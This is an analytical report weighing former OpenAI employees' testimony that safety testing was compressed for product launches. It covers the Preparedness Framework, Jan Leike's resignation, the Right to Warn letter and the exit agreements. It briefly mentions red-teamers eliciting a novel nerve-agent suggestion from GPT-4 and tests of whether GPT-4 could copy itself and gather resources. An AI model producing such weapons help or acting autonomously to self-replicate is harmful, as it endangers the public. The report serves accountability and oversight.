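# Former OpenAI employees' testimony that products outran safety processes

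## OpenAI's safety processes and what the former employees allege

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models behind it. Since May 2024, former employees have said that the company put product launches ahead of safety work. They have said this in posts, open letters, press interviews, a Senate hearing and a federal trial. Some had led safety research at OpenAI, and others spoke to reporters anonymously.

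Much of the former employees' complaint concerns priorities and atmosphere, which outsiders can hardly check. They also make a narrower claim, that OpenAI cut short the safety tests it runs before releasing a model. In this report, "testing compression" means that a model got less time for safety tests than OpenAI had planned, promised, or given earlier models. To judge the claim, readers need to know what the tests are, who reads the results, and who can stop a launch. These arrangements changed several times between 2022 and 2026.

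### From training to release

OpenAI's staff start by measuring whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The rules for these tests go back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, issued on 18 December 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Staff grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy (the ability to act, spread and improve itself without people); and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the weapons category, staff grade a model "medium" if it gives meaningful help to experts in the field and "high" if it lets someone with an introductory biology course create such a threat.

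Testers grade the model's risk once without safeguards, in a version tuned to be as dangerous as they can make it, and again with safeguards in place. OpenAI may release the model only if the grade with safeguards is medium or lower. OpenAI also repeats the tests during training, for instance whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubles.

OpenAI also uses red-teaming alongside the graded tests, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. The practice is older than the framework. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts, who worked on the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). Red-teamers also put the same weapons questions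 to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI (2023) told the UK AI Safety Summit that in some cases using the model saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy.

An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests a model, often before release. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found early versions ineffective at it. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that by July 2025 its outside evaluators were the US and UK government AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI has kept considerable discretion over outside evaluation. The 2023 framework promised audits by independent third parties but let the company decide how often. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,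 written to meet Californian and EU law, states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and its large investor Microsoft, then reviewed the results for GPT-4. The DSB approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first such model. The board had no say over whether to train a model.

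The December 2023 framework created another reviewer, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's leadership appoints its members from across the company for one-year terms. A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly to the SAG, which weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI (2024) included the SAG but not the DSB in the list of ten safety practices it published on 21 May 2024. The SAG may have become the main reviewer by then, though OpenAI did not say so.

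The SAG only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to launch a model and can do so without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board of directors can reverse his decision. A chief executive who launched a model despite the SAG's doubts about the evidence could therefore still be following the rules, which matters when assessing claims that OpenAI "ignored" its safety process. OpenAI strengthened the board's oversight in September 2024, when, according to its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

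The last part of the process is the system card, a document that OpenAI writes and publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Before July 2023 the company had published two, for the image generator DALL·E 2 and for GPT-4. Its current hub, *Deployment safety*, has cards and addenda for a family of GPT-6 models. For most releases, the card is nearly all the public sees of the process.

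Witnesses left OpenAI at different times, and each can speak only to the steps that existed while they were there.

| Step | In place from | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| System card | 2022 | DALL·E 2, then GPT-4 |
| Months of outside red-teaming | 2022 | Began well before GPT-4's release in March 2023 |
| Outside evaluation of autonomy | Before March 2023 | Alignment Research Center, on GPT-4 |
| DSB approval | GPT-4's review | Joint with Microsoft; releases only |
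| Graded risk categories and SAG review | December 2023 | Chief executive decides; board may reverse |
| Independent board committee on safety | September 2024 | Can delay a release |
| Separate written reports on capabilities and safeguards | April 2025 | Came with a revised framework |
| Outside assessors working on site | November 2026 | Pilot with four organisations |

The April 2025 change was part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also moved routine tests towards automation and reserved slower expert studies for cases where the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wants more evidence.

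In August 2026, OpenAI was again changing its safety framework after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, the first it had rated so high. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times said the team that runs the tests was disbanded in July, while OpenAI insisted that it still existed.

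OpenAI's newest documents also move safety checks earlier than launch. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, continue only if it has structured safety documentation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, introduces the company's on-site assessors, who come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Almost all the testimony concerns the arrangements that preceded these documents.

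### Four allegations

"OpenAI put products before safety" can mean at least four things, and press coverage tends to run them together.

The most concrete allegation is that OpenAI shortened its tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May, on a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The three people who described this pressure asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Post also reported that the company had invited staff to a party for the product before the tests began.

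The 2023 framework sets out grades, thresholds and a chain of command, but no minimum number of days for any test, so OpenAI could shorten its tests considerably without violating it. Judging whether testing was too short therefore requires another standard, which could be the company's past practice or what it said it needed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had spent "more than 6 months evaluating, testing, and improving" GPT-4 before its release. That figure is often used as the baseline, but it is imprecise because "improving" a model is partly product work. In its May 2024 list of practices, OpenAI wrote that for its next frontier model it would have to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches".

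Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of how much testing took place. When reports of much shorter reviews appeared in 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke answered that automation had let the company strike "a good balance", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If automated tests do in a day what took people a month, a shorter schedule need not mean weaker testing, though it might, since some dangers come to light only after a skilled person has spent weeks looking for them. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. The separate catastrophic-risk protocol could still have been rushed, as the three anonymous sources described.

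Another allegation is that a model went out without an internal approval that the company's own rules required. The best-known case involves GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested the model on Bing users there without clearance from the DSB. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but confirmed it after the investigation was published. By this account, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, so the episode is mainly evidence of what OpenAI did once it knew. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the lapse as "kind of completely ignored".

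Skipping a review is different from compressing the testing, but the two are related because reviewers should notice when testing was thin. A model may complete every test on schedule and then launch without approval, or it may receive approval after a rushed week of testing.

Former staff also say that safety research did not get the resources it needed, including computing power. In 2023 OpenAI said that it planned to give 20% of the compute it had secured by June of that year to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Even if the former staff are right, every product could have gone through its full tests, because the team worked mainly on systems that did not yet exist. Its work did overlap somewhat with product safety, since under the 2023 framework the Preparedness team was to call on Superalignment,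 among others, when it drew up recommended safeguards. But it is still an inference that release tests were short because researchers lacked compute, and former staff who saw the shortage did not necessarily see a short test.

The broadest allegation is about culture. According to a Bloomberg story on NDTV, Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, said publicly that OpenAI was putting product development ahead of safety. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a New York Times article saying that a group of current and former employees warned in June 2024 of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". If they are right, rushed tests become more likely, because the people who set launch dates would feel less need to move them. This is a reason to expect shortened testing, but showing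 that it happened requires an account from someone who saw it.

OpenAI itself seems to have thought the pressure plausible. The 2023 framework provided for yearly safety drills, partly to stress-test the company's emergency response "against the pressures of our business or our culture".

### What to ask of each witness

It matters whether witnesses saw or did what they describe, or learned of it from colleagues or documents. A witness's seniority is a poor guide to this. The head of a research team may know exactly how much compute the team requested and received, but know the timetable of the biology tests only from office conversation.

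Specific allegations are easier to check than general ones. If a former employee gives the model, the test, and the planned and actual dates, OpenAI could produce the schedule to correct any errors. No document could refute a claim as general as "safety came second".

It matters whether a witness spoke under oath and was cross-examined. A witness at a federal trial can be prosecuted for perjury and is questioned by a lawyer looking for weaknesses in the testimony. Senators also question witnesses, but OpenAI has no lawyer there to challenge the answers. Someone who posts on social media takes no oath and faces no questioner, but still puts their reputation at risk.

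The weight of a former employee's testimony depends partly on what they stood to gain or lose. Some went to competitors or built a public career on their criticism, which is a reason for caution. Others had company shares at risk or had signed a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company after leaving. Testimony that goes against the speaker's own interests generally deserves more weight. The weight of any account also depends on how likely the employee would have been to give it if the tests had been adequate, and on what the people who stayed silent would have said.

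It helps to distinguish whether OpenAI flatly denied an allegation, denied something slightly different, or admitted it with an excuse. A company's denial doesn't necessarily settle the matter, since Microsoft reversed its denial about the India test.

Outside evaluators sometimes publish how long they had with a model, and trials make some emails public, but most of the evidence that would settle the former employees' allegations stays inside OpenAI. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI documents its safety reports and decisions for its board and staff but has no duty to publish them. In September 2026, a US senator still had to ask by letter what the board's safety committee had done about breaches involving the company's AI agents, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2026).

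### The accounts by date

- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns and posts his reasons.
- June 2024: current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter, amid a dispute over the agreements that kept leavers silent.
- July 2024: anonymous employees describe the tests before the GPT-4o launch of that May.
- September 2024: William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testifies before the Senate.
- 2025: Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, criticises the company as reports of shorter testing appear.
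- April and May 2026: witnesses testify under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive.
- Autumn 2026: members of OpenAI's safety staff resign or lose their jobs.

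## Jan Leike's resignation statement, May 2024

On 15 May 2024 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), posted "I resigned" on X without giving a reason. He explained his decision in a thread two days later, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Leike had led the Superalignment team since July 2023 with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who resigned the same week. Sutskever left on friendlier terms, saying he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, a single system as smart as any person), as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

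Leike had probably run the team alone for the previous six months, so he was well placed to know what it asked for and what it received. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and people familiar with the team told Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, that Sutskever played no part in directing it after that (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Leike had also worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to the technology news site OODA Loop.

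In the thread, Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Silicon Republic quotes his list of neglected areas: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. "Preparedness" comes closest to release testing, because the team of that name ran the graded tests. Leike asked for more work in this area but did not allege that anyone had cut a test short.

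### The promised computing power

Outsiders can partly check Leike's complaint about computing power. He wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", was sometimes "struggling for compute", and was finding its research harder to do. He did not mention OpenAI's promise of 20%, though he had a personal stake in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published under his and Sutskever's names, announced the team, the promise and a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as "impressed" by the scale of the promise and as calling it the largest investment in alignment ever made.

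In July 2023, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. This was a looser promise than the usual summary, which is that the Superalignment team would get a fifth of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power, which would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more chips.

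Kahn reported on 21 May 2024 that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, citing about six people familiar with its work. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. They said OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and the team's share was always far below 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned the team down. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

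Five sources told Kahn that the team's compute shortage got worse after the boardroom fight of November 2023, which fits Leike's reference to the "past few months". Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Even if all this is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken its promise as written. One source told Kahn that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team existed for about ten months. At an even 5% a year, it would have been due roughly 4% of the July 2023 compute by then, so it could have received far less than 20% and still been on schedule. Kahn gives no figure for what it received.

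The refused requests are better evidence. They suggest that OpenAI's leaders did not treat the team as the priority they had announced, and they directly support Leike's statement that his team struggled for compute. In September 2024 Saunders (2024) likewise told the Senate that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. These accounts are not fully independent. A team member described frequent refusals in an earlier report that OODA Loop repeats, and that person may well be one of Kahn's sources. Still, Kahn named the executives involved and described how they made the decisions, so OpenAI could have answered him with specifics.

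OpenAI's answers concerned what its 20% promise had meant. On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI wrote in its list of safety practices that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI". In July, five U.S. senators (2024) cited the article and asked Altman whether the company would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a 1 August post, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july".

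Altman was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for a single team, but OpenAI had not promised it to safety work in general either. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's later wording, compute spent on those existing efforts would also count towards the 20%. That makes the promise much easier to keep and leaves open whether research on superintelligence got the amount that Leike and Sutskever announced. The promise covers four years, ending in July 2027.

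### The end of the team and the leaders' replies

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team as its leaders left. Kahn reports that after Leike's resignation the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun integrating their work more deeply with its research teams "weeks ago". If that is right, Leike may have been objecting partly to the reorganisation, though he did not say so.

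Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible merit in placing safety researchers within the main research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered", but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024.

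Altman first responded to the thread by writing that he was very sad to see Leike go, that "he's right we have a lot more to do", and that a longer post would follow. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a joint reply from himself and Altman on Saturday 18 May (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). The full text is in Brockman, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

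They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and had been laying the foundations for safe deployment. They said it now had to raise its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and that it had adopted the Preparedness Framework to make that work more systematic. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and said OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work about future ones.

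Altman and Brockman did not deny anything in Leike's thread or mention computing power, the 20% promise or the team that OpenAI had just disbanded. They used GPT-4, then fourteen months old, as their example of careful deployment, although OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that same week. They may have chosen GPT-4 because it was better known.

One passage in their reply is relevant to compressed testing. They wrote that they did not yet know when future, more capable systems would reach OpenAI's "safety bar for releases", and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI's two most prominent leaders had publicly accepted that a launch should wait for safety work. If the company later compromised its tests to meet a launch date, it departed from a standard its leaders had set.

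### "Safety culture and processes"

In his best-known sentence, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. "Processes" could cover the tests and approvals that come before a launch, how leaders divide compute, staff and attention between research and products, or both. Leike named no model, test or date that would settle which he meant, but his complaint about compute and his list of neglected areas suggest that he was thinking at least as much about research as about release testing.

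Some readers attributed claims to Leike that his thread did not make. In *OpenAI Exodus*, Mowshowitz (2024) summarised the thread as alleging that OpenAI had broken its explicit compute commitments and widely neglected safety, including the needs of the GPT-5 generation. Leike's list partly supports the charge of wide neglect. Mowshowitz added the claim about broken commitments, though reports from Leike's colleagues made it look plausible.

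Leike's timeline also fits poorly with a complaint about shortened tests. He wrote that the trouble getting compute had lasted months, but that products had been taking priority over safety for years. Those years probably include the long testing of GPT-4. If Leike thought products were already taking priority then, he was not mainly complaining that later models were tested for less time than GPT-4.

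It is also unclear how much of the release testing Leike saw, since his team worked mainly on future systems. As an executive he would have heard a good deal about it from colleagues, but that knowledge would be second-hand. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it, though that person may have been much more junior than Leike.

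How strongly the sentence supports a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sentence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Even if OpenAI had run every release test in full, Leike would still have been in a long dispute with its leaders and short of compute, and he could easily have written the same words. The ratio is therefore probably only a little above one for the claim that OpenAI compressed its testing. It is much higher for the claim that OpenAI under-resourced long-term safety research, since a research leader with plenty of compute would have had little reason to complain of struggling for it.

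### Leike's motives

On 28 May, eleven days after the thread, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, according to *The Breaking Point* (2025). Anthropic is a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, and it presents itself as the more safety-minded company. It stood to benefit from his criticism, and he may already have been discussing the job when he posted. He had also competed for resources within OpenAI and lost. Team leaders in that position often think their employer has its priorities wrong, and sometimes the employer has good reasons to use the resources elsewhere.

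Leike's plans at Anthropic are consistent with the reason he gave for leaving. He said he would "continue the superalignment mission" by working on scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), on getting stronger models to learn from weaker supervisors, and on automating alignment research. He had set out much the same programme for OpenAI in 2023. If he had had enough support for that work there, he would have had less reason to take it to a competitor.

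Leike also took a risk by speaking out, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. He had also publicly praised OpenAI's commitment less than a year earlier, so his complaint meant admitting that his confidence had been misplaced. Both facts make it more likely that he was sincere, but his statement still lacks details about testing.

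Other safety researchers left after Leike. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, including Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. Their departures suggest that the discontent went beyond one executive, though competitors were also hiring people with their skills.

Leike does not appear to have since added specifics to his account, such as a model, a test or a date. In April 2025, Obsolete reviewed the departures from OpenAI's safety teams and quoted the same sentence about shiny products.

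## The Right to Warn letter and the agreements that kept leavers silent, June 2024

On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Leike's thread, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including seven who had left and four who still worked there. Five of the seven former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signed anonymously, as did all four current employees. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, also signed. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and Saunders later reprinted it in his Senate testimony.

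The signatories argued that AI companies had a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how serious the risks were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the company. Whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

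They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with money or shares that a person has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
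4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle was the most disputed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first, but they wanted people to be free to go public until then. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product staff would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes his reply and one from Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who said colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. If Achiam was right about how product staff react, the employees most willing to speak out may have seen the least of how OpenAI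 prepared its launches.

The signatories do not allege in the letter that any company rushed a test. They mention no model, and OpenAI's name appears only beside the signatures. They could have written the same letter if every test had been completed in full, and Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. The letter is therefore almost no evidence that companies compressed their testing. It does explain why insiders are worth hearing when most of the evidence stays inside the company.

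### The signatories' own accounts

Several signatories said more in interviews and posts. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was the harshest. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI, in a story the NZ Herald reprinted.

Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more time and resources on guarding against risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo repeated this complaint about priorities, which was much like Leike's, in a thread on the day of the letter. He wrote that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, and that it never did.

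Kokotajlo came closer to describing the release process when he told Roose that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. An employee in his position could notice whether launches slipped, even without working on the tests. But reviews may seldom delay launches either because they are a formality or because the models are ready by the time they reach review. Kokotajlo was also at OpenAI during the long evaluation of GPT-4. His one concrete example was a second-hand report of a skipped review. He said he "was told" that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval.

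Kokotajlo also wrote in his resignation email, "I'm concerned we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions." He probably meant the whole effort to build AI close to human level, because the sentence follows his statement that neither the world nor OpenAI was ready for it. Quoted alone, the sentence could be mistaken for a complaint about hurried tests.

His forecasts affect how much weight his judgements deserve. He put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Someone who believes this would probably call almost any commercial AI company reckless, including one that met every testing schedule it set. His account of what he said to Altman depends much less on those forecasts.

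Hilton was milder, but he addressed testing time directly. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the Preparedness Framework "well-drafted and thorough" but warned that OpenAI was under great commercial pressure, and that the teams carrying out the framework "may have little recourse" if they got too little time to do their work properly. He did not say that this had happened. Five weeks later, the Washington Post reported almost exactly this situation in the testing of GPT-4o. Hilton may have heard something from former colleagues, or he may have noticed that the rules set no minimum time for any test.

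Ziegler worked on OpenAI's safety team from 2018 to 2021 and left before ChatGPT existed. O'Brien's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* quotes him on the "strong incentives to barrel ahead without adequate caution" in AI development generally. He also told Capital Brief that the company's vision for safety research had been really clear at first but "became less clear as time went on". Saunders, who left in February 2024, criticized how OpenAI released products. He told Roose that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things, seeing what happens and fixing them afterwards, but he did not name a specific model or test in the interview.

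Ziegler, Saunders and Kokotajlo had all left OpenAI before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The four anonymous employees were still there and may have seen the launch firsthand, but the letter includes no account of it.

Journalists noticed the lack of detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) warned that anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, and said the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times. It suggested that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them to say more.

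### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not dispute the letter. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told Roose that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She added that employees could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous "integrity hotline". Mowshowitz called this a non-response and preferred Google's decision not to comment.

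OpenAI gave a fuller answer in Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. It agreed with the call for government regulation and said it had a record of not releasing technology until the necessary safeguards were in place. It also argued that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products and would not subscribe if the products were unsafe. That argument may hold for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data or unreliable answers, but customers cannot know whether OpenAI thoroughly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons.

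OpenAI pointed to two channels for reporting concerns, the hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Both were internal at that point. The signatories had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, because an employee who thinks the company is breaking its own rules may not want to report this only to the company.

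### The exit agreements

The signatories' first principle targeted a practice that had become public less than three weeks earlier. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement itself secret, so they could not explain their silence.

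OpenAI enforced this through vested equity, the company shares that employees had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. Piper's second story, published by Vox on 22 May, describes the process from leaked documents. Departing employees had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested shares. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when the employees asked for more time to find a lawyer.

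One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him he could not take part in future "tender events". OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for these occasional sales, which the company organised. Someone excluded from them would keep the shares but might never be able to sell them.

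Kokotajlo also refused, believing at the time that he would lose his vested equity. Roose reports that it was worth about $1.7 million, and TIME reports about $2 million. In reply to a forum post by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say, so he was probably not withholding a particular scandal.

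After Piper's first story appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that the company had never taken back shares, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before.

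Piper's second story cast doubt on Altman's explanation. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and several passages in them allowed OpenAI to take shares back or block their sale. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day threat. Gizmodo took the papers as a sign that Altman did know. He may have signed a long legal document without reading it, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

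The episode helps in interpreting OpenAI's later denials. Its first statement to Piper may well have been accurate, since nobody has shown that it cancelled any shares. But the complaint was that OpenAI had threatened to cancel them, and the threat was enough to keep people quiet.

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would drop the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented him and other employees without charge, said that the company restored it, according to Mowshowitz.

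Outsiders could not easily tell how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon after the announcement, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. In some emails OpenAI released people outright, while in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who left when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, said his email freed him to criticise the company but not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he had to ask permission to mention it.

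Piper and Hilton both replied under the post that the release was broad. Piper had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the announcement, and all later told her OpenAI had released them. She named Sutskever as one of the exceptions, because his agreement was mutual. His warm farewell message in May is therefore weak evidence that he was content with OpenAI's approach to safety.

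### Complaints to regulators and Congress

In July the dispute turned to whether OpenAI's contracts had broken the law. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and that their lawyers wrote to its chairman on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress.

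A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret, even where the terms broke securities law, and they had to waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI and make the company tell past and present staff about their right to report.

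If the allegations are correct, the contracts discouraged reports to the government as well as to the press. The contracts don't show how OpenAI tested its models, but a lack of official complaints about testing before mid-2024 would also be weak evidence that the testing was adequate. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed.

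OpenAI had already given other senators some answers in a letter of 31 July, which the Office of Senator Warren (2024) cites. The company said it had opened its anonymous hotline in March 2024, that its handbook now included staff's right to report to any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. It also still described the DSB as part of its release process, though it had left the DSB off its public list of safety practices two months earlier.

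On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent Altman more pointed questions. They asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. They also asked for a detailed account of every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. Complete answers would have done more than most later testimony to settle whether OpenAI skipped reviews.

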